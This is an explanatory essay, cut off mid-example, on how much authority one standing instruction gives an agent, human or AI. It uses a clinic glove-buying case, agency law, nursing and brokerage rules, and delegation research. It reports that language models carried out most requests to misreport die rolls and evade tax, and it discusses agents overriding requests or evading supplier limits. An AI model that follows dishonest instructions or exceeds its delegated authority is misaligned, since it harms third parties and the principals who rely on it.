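# How far one instruction to pursue an objective authorises an agent's later decisions

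## What is being handed over when someone gives an agent an objective?

Delegation means giving another party a task to carry out on one's behalf. Lawyers and economists call the party who delegates the *principal* and the party who takes on the task the *agent*. The principal may be a person or an organisation, such as a company or a hospital, and the agent may be an employee, an outside firm or a piece of software. Some tasks end the same day, but others last for months, and the agent makes many decisions under a single instruction. For example, a landlord who tells a letting agent to keep a flat occupied will never see most of the decisions that follow, such as who gets a viewing or whether to lower the rent slightly.

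Lawyers have long asked how much one instruction permits, and economists took up the question later. It now arises in computing too, because people have begun to give software objectives in ordinary language. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what users expect when they delegate to AI agents, notes that these agents work from vague, under-specified instructions, which leaves them more room to decide how to do the task.

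### The basic terms

In law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is also *fiduciary*, meaning that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. In economics, Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines agency as a contract to perform some service for the principal which "involves delegating some decision making authority to the agent". The two definitions are compatible, but the legal one stresses the control the principal keeps, while the economic one stresses the decisions the principal gives away. A loosely worded instruction leaves it unclear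 which decisions those are.

Computer scientists use the word *agent* differently from lawyers and economists. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that the standard computer science textbook describes a rational agent as something that perceives its surroundings and selects the action it expects to score best on a performance measure. That definition doesn't include a principal, and a chess program meets it. This report uses *agent* as law and economics do, and applies it to software only when the software acts for somebody.

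An *objective* is a result the principal wants, stated without fixing every step towards it. Writing in 1999 about software agents, Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, treated a task as a pair: an action and the state of the world that the action brings about. On their account, anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, and may not know which action that is. (They call this open delegation, as against closed delegation, where the principal hands over a fully specified action.)

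A *standing instruction* is one that the principal gives once and intends to apply to many later occasions. An example is "never let the cupboard fall below 40 boxes", as opposed to "order 40 boxes today". AI developers now write standing instructions for their systems too.

*Authority* is the set of acts that the agent may do on the principal's behalf. The principal may state part of it, and the rest is *implied authority*, which the agent may reasonably infer from the instruction and its purpose. *Discretion* is the set of choices that the instruction leaves to the agent. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. If a principal tells an agent to buy 40 boxes of a particular brand from a particular supplier at list price, the agent has authority to spend the principal's money but almost no discretion over how to spend it.

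### A clinic and its gloves

Suppose the manager of a medical clinic tells a purchasing agent, once, to keep the clinic stocked with gloves at the lowest cost. Over the next year the agent places 100 orders, about two a week. Along the way it does five things:

- (a) It reorders from the usual supplier.
- (b) It switches to a cheaper brand.
- (c) It signs a two-year contract.
- (d) It opens a second account to get round a supplier's limit on how much each customer may buy.
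- (e) It hands price negotiation to another agent.

Which of these did the manager authorise?

Reordering can conflict with the words "lowest cost", even though it is the most routine of the five acts and looks like the safest, since it is presumably what she had in mind. The conflict arises if the usual supplier has raised its price and a rival now sells the same box for less.

The manager's wording supports switching brands. But switching also affects whether nurses can work in the gloves, which she did not mention, perhaps because she took it for granted. Her wording leaves unclear whether she meant any gloves or gloves like the ones already in the cupboard.

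The contract may well lower the price per box, but it also commits the clinic's money beyond the year of the 100 orders and makes it expensive for the manager to change her mind. Whether it serves the objective depends on the period over which she wanted the lowest cost, which she didn't specify.

The second account involves an outsider, the supplier, who set the limit. The manager may not know that the limit exists. She might have been happy to open the account herself, or appalled at the idea, and the instruction doesn't directly show which.

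The manager picked one agent and now has a second, the negotiator, whom she has never met. But finding a better negotiator could be how a competent buyer gets the lowest price.

These cases are hard partly because of what the instruction leaves out. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that act on their own initiative, uses the term *mandate* for a record of what the agent may do, which the principal creates and can revoke. A mandate sets the goal, scope, duration, risk tolerance and any constraints. The manager's sentence gives a goal and leaves most of the rest blank. Much of the trouble with the two-year contract comes from the missing duration, and much of the trouble with the second account comes from the missing constraints. The agent has to fill in these blanks, and the paper identifies this step as one of the first places where delegation can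 fail, because any difference between what the principal meant and what the agent understood carries into later behaviour. A single misreading at the start could therefore affect all 100 orders.

The extremes are much easier to agree on. Open Casebook's *Agency*, an American teaching text, gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes. The repairer hardly needs separate permission to pick up a half-inch socket and turn it counterclockwise, but the request doesn't cover opening a research laboratory to develop new braking technology. The glove purchases fall somewhere between the two, as do most requests people now make of AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He asks whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether there are unstated limits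 on its conduct, when it must come back for consent, and whether it may pass work to other agents. The clinic example raises the same questions, though the sums are different.

### Permission, quality of choice and responsibility

Kolt also asks who should be liable when harm occurs. Liability, whether the agent had permission to act, and whether it chose well are separate matters, but they are easy to confuse because "was the agent right to do that?" can refer to any of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI systems, similarly distinguishes authority, responsibility and accountability as things that a delegation transfers.

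Whether an agent had permission to make a decision is a separate question from whether the decision was good. Suppose the manager had explicitly told the agent that it could switch brands, and it picked gloves that tear. It had permission and used it badly, or was merely unlucky if nothing it could have found out beforehand would have warned it. Now suppose she had forbidden any contract longer than a month, and the agent signed one for two years just before prices doubled. The clinic saves a lot of money, but the agent had no permission to sign. The manager may be glad to adopt the contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but she would need to do so only because the agent lacked the authority when it signed.

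Much research on delegation concerns how well agents choose. *Babysitting AI Agents* examines whether agents use their authority as users expect, rather than what authority users transfer. Jensen and Meckling suspect that an agent with its own interests will not always choose what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, but there is usually still a gap between what the agent decides and what would serve the principal best. Jensen and Meckling call the cost of that gap the *residual loss*, and add it to the spending on monitoring and guarantees to get the total cost of the arrangement. All three costs can arise even when the agent stays within its authority.

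Who is responsible for an agent's decision sometimes depends on what the agent was permitted to do. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe an agent whose principal allows up to $100 for an overnight delivery, but who spends $150. If the overspending falls outside the agent's authority, the agent must make up the $50 difference.

However, an agent can sometimes bind the principal to a deal she did not authorise. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, which also appears in the American Law Institute's text, this happens when the other side reasonably believes that the agent has authority because of something the principal said or did. If the clinic manager had introduced the agent to suppliers as the person in charge of all purchasing, a supplier might be able to hold the clinic to the two-year contract even though she had privately forbidden it. An overview from the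 University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) distinguishes the duties that principal and agent owe each other from the effects of agency on third parties. The agent would therefore have breached its duty to the clinic by signing the contract, but the clinic would still be bound to the supplier.

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline's defence before a civil tribunal was essentially that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for a discount it had not wanted to offer. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who misbehaves can face financial and even criminal penalties, whereas a software agent cannot, so the loss has to fall on some person or company.

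What follows is mainly about which later acts a single instruction permits. It also covers how much permission it is wise to give, which a principal does best to decide before giving the instruction. The two questions can have different answers. For example, the manager might have clearly authorised two-year contracts and been foolish to do so.

### Why the instruction leaves so much open

If the manager tried to avoid most of these puzzles by writing out all 100 orders in advance, the attempt would fail. The classic explanation comes from Hayek (1945), who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* against central planning of a whole economy's production. He argued that much of the knowledge that matters concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a ship sailing half-empty or a surplus that someone could draw on during a shortage. Decisions that depend on such facts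 have to go to the "man on the spot", because the people close to the facts know them and a central planner working from statistics does not.

The same reasoning applies on the smaller scale of a supply cupboard. The purchasing agent may hear that a distributor is clearing its stock, and the stock may be gone before the manager reads the agent's message. Hayek also held that economic problems arise only because of change. If glove prices and patient numbers didn't change, the manager could write the year's orders in an afternoon, and the agent would need hardly any discretion.

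Falcone and Castelfranchi make much the same argument about software. They expect autonomous agents to be most useful where the user lacks up-to-date local knowledge, expertise, or the ability to react in time, and they conclude that such agents need autonomy. They also acknowledge that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the more likely it is to produce something the user didn't expect.

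Often the principal simply lacks the time to say more. Desai and Riedl describe a boss who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant knows the goal but must choose among delivery services at $75, $100 and $150. The boss could have settled this in ten seconds, but a principal who stops to settle every such question saves little by delegating.

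Adding more words does not always help either, because objectives are hard to state completely. Desai and Riedl give the example of a self-driving car instructed to be safe. A car that never leaves the garage would follow that instruction but be useless. The manager's sentence has the same weakness, because a cupboard full of very cheap gloves that nobody can wear would literally satisfy it.

The agent also has gaps in its knowledge. Hayek accepted that the man on the spot needs some information about the wider economy as well as local facts to decide well, and in a market he gets it largely from prices. The purchasing agent can learn a lot about suppliers from glove prices, but it can't learn from them that the clinic plans to close for a month in the summer, or how much extra the manager would pay to avoid a dispute with a supplier she has known for years. She could have put some of this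 into the instruction if she had thought of it.

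## How does delegating judgement differ from delegating execution?

The clinic manager can't write out the year's orders in advance, so she has to delegate some decisions along with the buying. How much she delegates depends on how she words the instruction. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat closed and open delegation as the two ends of a scale. "Order 40 boxes of Brand A from the usual supplier this morning" is at the closed end, and "keep the cupboard full" is at the open end.

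Most instructions fall between the two, and the parties may disagree about where. If the manager says "get the usual gloves", she may believe she has specified everything, while the agent takes her to mean any glove of the usual type and starts comparing brands. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect conflicts when principal and agent read the same words at different levels of detail.

### What an open instruction hands over

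A principal can leave open how to do something, when to do it, or both. "Keep the cupboard full" leaves open how. Falcone and Castelfranchi give a form that leaves open when, "if it is the case, then do x", where the principal doesn't specify the condition at all and the agent decides what counts as "the case".

A clinic could tell an agent "if glove stock falls below 40 boxes, order 40 more" or "order 40 more boxes of gloves when we need them". The action is the same, but the first instruction only requires the agent to count boxes. Under the second, it has to decide what counts as needing gloves, which means forecasting patient numbers and delivery times and judging how bad it would be to run out for a day. Every day that it orders nothing, it is also deciding that the clinic doesn't need gloves yet. Even a fully specified condition can require some judgement if it is hard to test. To apply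 "if the supplier's price rises above the market rate", for example, the agent would have to work out what the market rate is.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's central claim is that anyone who openly delegates an action necessarily delegates some *meta-actions* too, which are actions that concern other actions. The agent must at least search for a plan and apply it, and sometimes it must choose between alternatives. If the principal hasn't picked the action that will produce the result, the agent must pick it. So when the manager asks for a stocked cupboard at the lowest cost, she also delegates the choice of supplier, unless she says she is keeping it.

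The manager's instruction requires the agent to look for plans, but that doesn't mean she has delegated every choice the search turns up. An agent looking for cheap gloves may well discover that a second account would get round the supplier's limit. Her instruction doesn't authorise it to adopt that plan just because its search found it.

The amount of judgement a principal delegates also depends on who checks the work. The manager can count the boxes herself, ask a third party to count them, leave the counting to the agent, or let nobody count. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat an agent as more autonomous when the principal gives up the checking or hands it to the agent, even if the task stays the same. They expect principals to combine these arrangements according to which of the agent's abilities they trust. A manager might trust the agent to place orders and choose suppliers, but not to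 report its own mistakes honestly.

### When the agent improves on the request

An agent can also take on more judgement than the principal gave it, to be more helpful. Falcone and Castelfranchi grade an agent's help by how far it departs from the request. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), which reports a museum experiment based on their theory, lists seven levels. Suppose the manager has asked for 40 boxes of Brand A from the usual supplier.

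- Literal help: the agent orders exactly that.
- Sub help: the agent achieves only part of the task. The supplier has 25 boxes left, and the agent buys those.
- Overhelp: the agent does more than she asked without changing her plan. It orders the 40 boxes and adds ten because flu season is coming.
- Critical help: the agent gets her the result by another route, buying 40 boxes of Brand A from a rival that can deliver sooner.
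- Critical sub help: the agent changes the route and still achieves only part of the task. It goes to the rival, which has 25 boxes.
- Critical overhelp: the agent buys 50 boxes from the rival.
- Hyper-critical help: the agent serves an interest that she hadn't considered, and neither does what she asked nor fully delivers the result. It notices that paying for the gloves would leave the clinic unable to pay wages on Friday, and orders none.

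Following an instruction literally isn't always safe. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations to describe the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. The paper warns that when agents pass work along a chain, a wide zone could let a small misunderstanding spread down the whole chain because no agent questions it. It argues that agents should recognise when a request seems harmless but is ambiguous enough to query.

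However, an agent that departs from the request makes a decision that the principal may have thought was hers. Falcone and Castelfranchi think this usually causes no lasting conflict, because the agent means well and the principal has normally *entitled* it to take such initiatives, meaning that both parties know she is committed not to oppose what the agent does or be astonished by it. Whether the manager would be astonished is a useful test for implied authority. Ten extra boxes probably wouldn't astonish her, but an empty cupboard might until she heard about the wages.

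If the agent isn't entitled to make a change, they see two possible problems. The change may damage the principal's plans, for example because a colleague has already ordered extra gloves for flu season, or because the agent is wrong about what its action will achieve. The agent may also overstep its role, even if everything turns out well.

The museum experiment suggests that people distinguish between these complaints. At the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome, a small humanoid robot called Nao offered 84 visitors virtual tours on a screen. Visitors named an artistic period they liked. When giving literal help, the robot picked the most important works from that period. When giving critical help, it also considered things such as the visitor's tolerance for crowds, and could include major works from other periods. Visitors were more satisfied with the tours when the robot gave critical help,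 but less satisfied with its behaviour. The researchers had predicted that visitors would prefer critical help in every respect.

This is one low-stakes experiment, and the visitors may simply have disliked having their request changed without warning. But the result fits the distinction between an agent choosing well and having the authority to choose.

### Who remains responsible

*A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) sets out a formal language in which a principal who hands over a decision remains responsible for it. The operator $S_xA$ means that agent $x$ is responsible for achieving a state of affairs $A$, and $T_x\alpha$ means that $x$ is responsible for the execution of an action $\alpha$. This distinction roughly matches the one between open and closed delegation. "Keep the cupboard full" makes the purchasing agent responsible for a state, and "place this order" makes it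 responsible for an action. The agent doesn't have to perform the action personally, since $x$ can satisfy $T_x\alpha$ by ordering somebody else to do $\alpha$.

The operators can sit inside one another, which lets Norman and Reed express delegation. Call the manager $m$ and the purchasing agent $p$. Their axiom for actions is then

$$S_mT_p\alpha \rightarrow T_m\alpha$$

In words: if the manager is responsible for the purchasing agent's being responsible for placing the order, then the manager is responsible for placing the order. Their axiom for states has the same form:

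$$S_mS_pA \rightarrow S_mA$$

If the manager is responsible for the purchasing agent's being responsible for a full cupboard, then she is responsible for a full cupboard. Both axioms express the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, roughly "whoever acts through another acts himself", which the logician Brian Chellas had earlier turned into an axiom. Delegation in this logic leaves the purchasing agent responsible too, because $S_mT_p\alpha$ also implies $T_p\alpha$.

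Belnap and Perloff, who developed a rival theory of action, can't accept these axioms because they assume that every combination of choices by different agents is possible. If so, nothing the manager chooses can guarantee what the purchasing agent will bring about, and $S_mS_pA$ is false whenever $m$ and $p$ are different agents. Whether one agent can be responsible for another's responsibility therefore depends on how strong a notion of responsibility we use. Norman and Reed's notion is weak enough to allow it, and is closer to how people talk about managers.

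Norman and Reed's hardest example adds the passage of time. A consultant releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and murders his family. Norman and Reed consider two axioms for such cases. Under the weaker one, the consultant is responsible for the possibility that the family would be murdered, which is the kind of responsibility that matters in a negligence case. Under the stronger one, it is possible that the consultant will be responsible for the murder itself. They argue that legal systems don't generally accept the stronger axiom, and that many social systems shouldn't either. A principal who makes a harm possible is responsible for creating that possibility, which is different from being responsible for the harm.

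The logic also has a gap where open delegation gets difficult. Falcone and Castelfranchi tie every delegated result to an action, but Norman and Reed deliberately include no general link between responsibility for states and responsibility for actions, because which actions produce which results is a matter of cause and effect, not logic. Suppose the purchasing agent fills the cupboard by opening the second account. The axioms make the manager responsible for the full cupboard, but they don't by themselves make her responsible for opening the account. For that, she would have to be responsible for the agent's being responsible for that particular action, which is the point in dispute.

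### How brokers and nurses draw the line

Some professions have written rules on which decisions a person may hand over, and how. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, prohibits a broker from exercising "any discretionary power" in a customer's account without prior written authorisation (*3260. Discretionary Accounts*). The customer must name the individual who will have the power, and the firm must accept the account in writing.

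There is an exception, which FINRA last amended in 2019. If the customer orders a definite amount of a specified security, the broker may choose the time and the price without written authorisation. This freedom lasts only until the end of the business day, unless the customer signs and dates a written instruction to the contrary. (Certain standing orders from institutions are exempt from the time limit.)

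FINRA treats what to buy and how much as judgement, and when to buy and at what price as something close to execution. This is probably because the customer has already settled the main features of the trade, so the broker's choices can take her only so far from what she asked for. That explains the distinction better than timing being easy, since a broker who waits until the afternoon can lose the customer more money than one who picks the wrong one of two similar shares. The one-day limit on freedom over timing also fits this explanation, because the broker would have much more latitude if that freedom lasted for months.

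If FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts applied to the clinic, "buy 40 boxes of Brand A today at the best price you can get" would count as execution. "Keep us stocked at the lowest cost" would need written authority because it leaves the brand and quantity to the agent. Even with written authority, FINRA forbids trades that are excessive in size or frequency given the customer's resources, and it requires firms to approve each discretionary order promptly and review discretionary accounts often.

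Nurses work under a stricter rule. *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), a joint statement by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, applies where a state's nursing law doesn't address the matter. A licensed nurse may delegate a specific activity or procedure to someone with the right training, such as a nursing assistant, but "cannot delegate nursing judgment" or any activity that involves it. The nurse should make sure the assistant understands that they must consult the nurse before making any decision or change while carrying out the activity. The assistant can't pass the activity on to anyone else. The patient's condition must be stable, and if it changes, the assistant must tell the nurse, who then reconsiders whether to delegate the activity.

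When a nurse delegates an activity to an assistant, the assistant is responsible for the activity and the nurse stays accountable for the patient. Norman and Reed's logic divides responsibility in much the same way.

A customer can delegate investment judgement, but a nurse can't delegate nursing judgement. One likely reason is that the customer's decisions affect her own money, while the nurse's affect a patient's body. The nurse is already acting for the patient, who relies on her training.

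People without professional rules to follow also split tasks between themselves and AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) analysed 2,156 written answers about how people wanted AI to be involved in nine kinds of task. About 66% of the answers described assistance or collaboration, 48% described the AI carrying out the task by itself, and 26% described both. Autonomous execution was most popular for procedural work, appearing in 77% of answers about scheduling appointments and 70% of those about translation. One participant wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof, so that the participant could still check the result.

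Translation is an odd entry on the list of procedural work, since a translator makes choices in nearly every sentence. Perhaps people will delegate a lot of judgement when they don't mind whose judgement is used, or when they don't know the language and so can't make the choices themselves.

### Can the line survive if all execution needs judgement?

A nursing assistant who may not make decisions still has to notice that a patient has turned pale and decide that this is worth mentioning. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept more generally that delegating to an autonomous agent always involves some openness, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. If that is right, pure execution does not exist, and it is fair to ask whether a rule can depend on it.

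California's courts have had to distinguish judgement from execution because state law protects public employees from liability for "discretionary" acts but not for "ministerial" ones, in which they just carry out a duty. The court in *Ne Casek v. City of Los Angeles* concluded that no mechanical separation was possible, quoting an earlier judge who found it hard to imagine an official act that left no discretion at all, "even if it involved only the driving of a nail". The court in *Elton v. County of Orange* reasoned that if judges read "discretion" literally, public employees would be immune for everything they did or failed to do, and the limit on immunity would have no effect.

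In Johnson v. State of California (1968), the Supreme Court of California kept the distinction but declined to sort acts by the literal meaning of the words. It asked whether the official was making a basic policy decision or putting one into effect. Prison Legal News' *California* describes how the court used this approach nearly four decades later in the case of a man named Perez-Torres, whose parole the state had revoked even though he wasn't on parole. The court held that officials were immune for the decision to revoke, because it was a basic policy decision. They were not immune for keeping him in jail after they knew, or should have known, that they had the wrong man, because that was only carrying the decision out. Realising that a prisoner is the wrong man takes some thought, so the court can't have been separating the acts by how much thinking each involved.

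A rule can therefore rest on a difference of degree, as speed limits do, if people can tell which side of the line most cases fall on and will accept some odd results near it. FINRA lists the choices that require written authority (the security and the amount) instead of trying to measure judgement, so anyone can check an order against the list. One odd result is that a broker needs written authority to swap one fund for a nearly identical one, but not to gamble on the price falling before the market closes.

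The nursing guidelines rely on the much vaguer phrase "nursing judgment". That works because they also require the nurse to be available for questions. A rule that vague would work badly for a purchasing agent whose manager reads messages once a week.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that the system estimate the probability that an action meets all the conditions of the delegation, then compare it with a threshold that never falls as actions become more serious. The agent acts if the probability reaches the threshold, asks in borderline cases, and otherwise refuses or escalates. For the clinic, a 90% chance that the manager would approve might be enough for a reorder but not for a two-year contract. The rule gives a definite answer in every case, but someone has to estimate the probability. If the agent does so, the rule depends on the same judgement it is meant to limit.

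### Giving a rule, an example or a goal

How a principal delegates can also change what she is willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a task that tempts people to cheat. Participants all saw the same ten die rolls, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant therefore earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

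In the first study, 597 people were randomly assigned either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote rules specifying which number the program should report for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The table leaves out those who chose to report for themselves.

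| How the participant handled the reports | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest, both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 152 | 205 | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

The large fall from 95% to 15% appeared in both studies. Some of it may come from how the researchers classified participants. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who turned it one notch towards profit was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, so the classification can't explain all of it.

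Köbis and colleagues explain this by saying that people find it uncomfortable to see themselves as dishonest, and can avoid much of that discomfort if they never have to spell out the lie. Someone writing rules has to enter "when the roll is one, report six", while someone setting the dial only has to ask for profit. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. They had not expected honesty to fall by 20 points among the rule-writers, who did have to spell out the lie. Delegating seems to have made people somewhat less honest even when they delegated only execution.

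A third study suggests that not all open instructions encourage cheating. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, for both human and AI agents. By the participants' own classification, about 25% of these instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. Ordinary language can be as vague as a dial, but perhaps having to put what they want into words makes many people hesitate.

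The researchers then gave the instructions to human agents and to four language models, all since superseded. Across this study and a similar one about tax evasion, the human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The most effective remedy was to add a specific prohibition at the end of the principal's instruction, saying that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about honesty and fairness were much less effective.

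In practice, delegating execution leaves clearer evidence of what a principal authorised than delegating judgement does. A rule for misreporting a die roll shows that she wanted the misreporting. An instruction to "maximize profit" normally shows much less, because it could come from someone who wanted cheating or from someone who never thought about it. The experiment was unusual because lying was the only way to make extra money from a die roll, so turning the dial towards profit had one obvious meaning. The manager's "lowest cost" can be pursued honestly in many ways, such as buying in bulk or switching brands, so her words alone can't show that she wanted the second account.

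## Is a standing instruction one decision or many?

The clinic manager gave one instruction, and the purchasing agent placed 100 orders. If an order in September turns out badly, we could look for its justification in what the manager said in January or in what the agent knew in September. Where we look depends on how many decisions we think there were, and there are three plausible answers.

On the *single-decision view*, the instruction is the decision and everything afterwards carries it out. This view works best at the closed end of the scale of delegation. If the manager says "whenever stock falls below 40 boxes, order 40 boxes of Brand A from the usual supplier", the agent makes no new decision when it places an order in June. Asking why it ordered that day leads back to the reasons for the rule. The view also explains why people give standing instructions. If each of the 100 orders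 needed fresh reasons from the manager, she would have delegated little more than the task of placing them.

On the *many-decisions view*, each choice that the instruction left open is a new decision and needs its own justification. The strongest argument for this view comes from facts the manager couldn't have known. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a batch of gloves in August because they split, and in September the agent buys some of that batch from a reseller who is selling it off cheaply. The agent can't defend the purchase by citing the manager's instruction, because she gave it before the recall and the agent knew about the recall.

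On the *authorisation view*, the manager decides once what the agent may do, and the agent decides many times how to use that permission. Under FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts, for example, one written authorisation covers many trades. This view separates whether the agent was permitted to make a choice from whether the choice was good. Its weakness is that it leaves open how far the authorisation extends.

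### What deciding on a goal leaves undecided

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Someone who decides in March to visit her sister in August has made a real decision, but she hasn't chosen between the train and the plane, and she may not need to for months.

His later paper, *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), describes how such a plan, in the meantime, settles some practical questions about the future, raises the problem of how to achieve what the planner has settled on, and rules out some possible solutions. The manager's decision settles that the clinic will have gloves and that cost matters. It raises the questions of which supplier to use, how much to buy and when. It also rules out some options, such as buying luxury gloves at three times the price, or saving money by letting the gloves run out.

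Bratman also thinks that rational planners should keep their plans consistent, settle on means to their ends, and not keep reopening what they have settled. This last norm matters most to anyone with limited time to think. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies it to the design of an artificial agent, where a major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do. For example, a purchasing agent would waste time if it reconsidered twice a week whether the clinic needed gloves.

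If Bratman is right, a goal leaves more open than the single-decision view implies, but settles more than the many-decisions view does. The agent in September doesn't have to justify buying gloves, only its choice of which gloves to buy.

However, Bratman's theory is mainly about people who fill in their own plans. The woman visiting her sister knows why she wants to go and what else she has planned for August, and she can cancel the trip if it starts to look foolish. The purchasing agent has only the manager's words and whatever it can infer from them. It can't filter its options by plans the manager hasn't mentioned, such as the summer closure. If the agent concludes that the goal has become foolish, it may have no authority to drop it. So when the manager's plan leaves a question open, the agent isn't automatically authorised to settle it.

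### A rule creates a disposition

Programmed machines are a useful test of the single-decision view because a programmer can sometimes fix in advance exactly what a machine will do. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) examine the claim that the morality of giving a machine a rule is just the morality of the acts the rule produces. They call this claim the Reduction to Acts Thesis. It says that we may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be allowed to do the same thing in it.

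Francis and Karhu argue that the thesis is false, and that it can be right to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person. If the thesis were true, a programmer could go through the possible situations one at a time, work out what a person should do in each, and program the machine to do that. The programmer would not need to consider the rule as a whole separately.

Their argument begins with what programming does. Suppose you program a car to brake as sharply as possible whenever it would otherwise hit a pedestrian. You have given the car a *disposition*, a settled tendency to brake whenever certain conditions arise, rather than caused a single act of braking. The car may meet those conditions several times or never. The manager who tells her agent to "reorder at 40 boxes" does something similar, although a human agent's disposition is less reliable because people forget instructions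 and reconsider them.

Other people can react to a disposition before anything triggers it, which is one way it differs from an act. Francis and Karhu imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots programmed to respond to any hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, which would predictably kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. The department tells the public, so would-be kidnappers know they would almost certainly die, and probably nobody takes hostages. Francis and Karhu think programming the robots this way may well be permissible. But if someone did take hostages, it seems wrong for a human operator to order a robot to kill everyone in the building.

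They take the idea from Derek Parfit, who argued that when others can see our dispositions, we can be better off being disposed to do things that are bad for us. The hostage example works only if the kidnappers know about the rule, believe it and respond rationally. Otherwise, the robots kill hostages with no benefit.

Purchasing has milder versions of this. An agent might have a known policy of leaving any supplier that raises its price halfway through an order. Leaving could cost the clinic money, so an accountant who looked only at that order would call it a mistake. The policy could still save money overall if it deters suppliers from raising prices this way. An agent that reconsidered the policy each time would lose that benefit if suppliers knew it did this, which gives the single-decision view some support.

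### Rules that will hardly ever apply

A programmer also knows less than someone who faces the situation. For example, she doesn't know whether it will ever arise. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves based an argument on this in a 2017 chapter called *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book containing the chapter, their broader position is that robots aren't really moral agents, so an ethics for robots should look only at consequences, but that it may still be wrong for humans to build such robots.

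Francis and Karhu describe the argument as starting from the common belief that we may not kill one person to cure headaches, however many there are. Talbot and colleagues suggest that this constraint may weaken faster than the probability of killing falls, while our reason to provide a benefit weakens only in proportion to its probability. If so, it might be permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. It might then also be permissible to program a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, if there is only a 0.01% chance that it will ever face that choice.

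Francis and Karhu reply that it would be surprising if reasons against harming people differed in this way from reasons to benefit them. They also point out that the argument doesn't survive mass production. Suppose each self-driving car has a 0.01% chance of getting into a certain kind of collision, and a company expects to sell 100,000 cars. If the cars' chances are independent, the probability that none of them ever gets into that collision is

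$$0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

or about 0.0045%. The company should expect about ten such collisions. An engineer who thinks about one car can call the case too rare to matter, but the company is writing a rule for all of them and can be almost certain that the rule will apply.

The same arithmetic applies to one agent that acts many times. If each glove order carries a 1% chance that the cheapest supplier is selling faulty stock, the chance of encountering faulty stock at least once in 100 orders is about 63%. The manager should therefore consider this possibility when she words the instruction, even if the agent could reasonably ignore it on most mornings.

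### Justifying a rule before anyone knows whom it will harm

The programmer may also not know who will gain and who will lose. Francis and Karhu's main example is a medical robot that looks after three unconscious patients with the same rare disease. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has type B and Annabelle has type AB. The disease will soon progress to an A, B or AB stage, each equally likely, and the stage will be the same for all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two unless someone treats them.

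The robot can give a drug to all three patients or to none. The drug reverses the effect of the disease, so the patient who would have survived dies and the other two recover.

| Stage the disease reaches | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

Francis and Karhu compare three versions of the choice.

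- In Case One, the disease has already progressed and a human operator knows which stage it has reached. If it is the A stage, giving the drug means knowingly killing Ali, who would otherwise be fine, to save the other two. Most people think this is wrong.
- In Case Two, the disease has progressed but the operator doesn't know to which stage, and must decide immediately. Each patient dies in two of the three stages without the drug and in one of the three with it. The drug therefore cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and giving it seems permissible.
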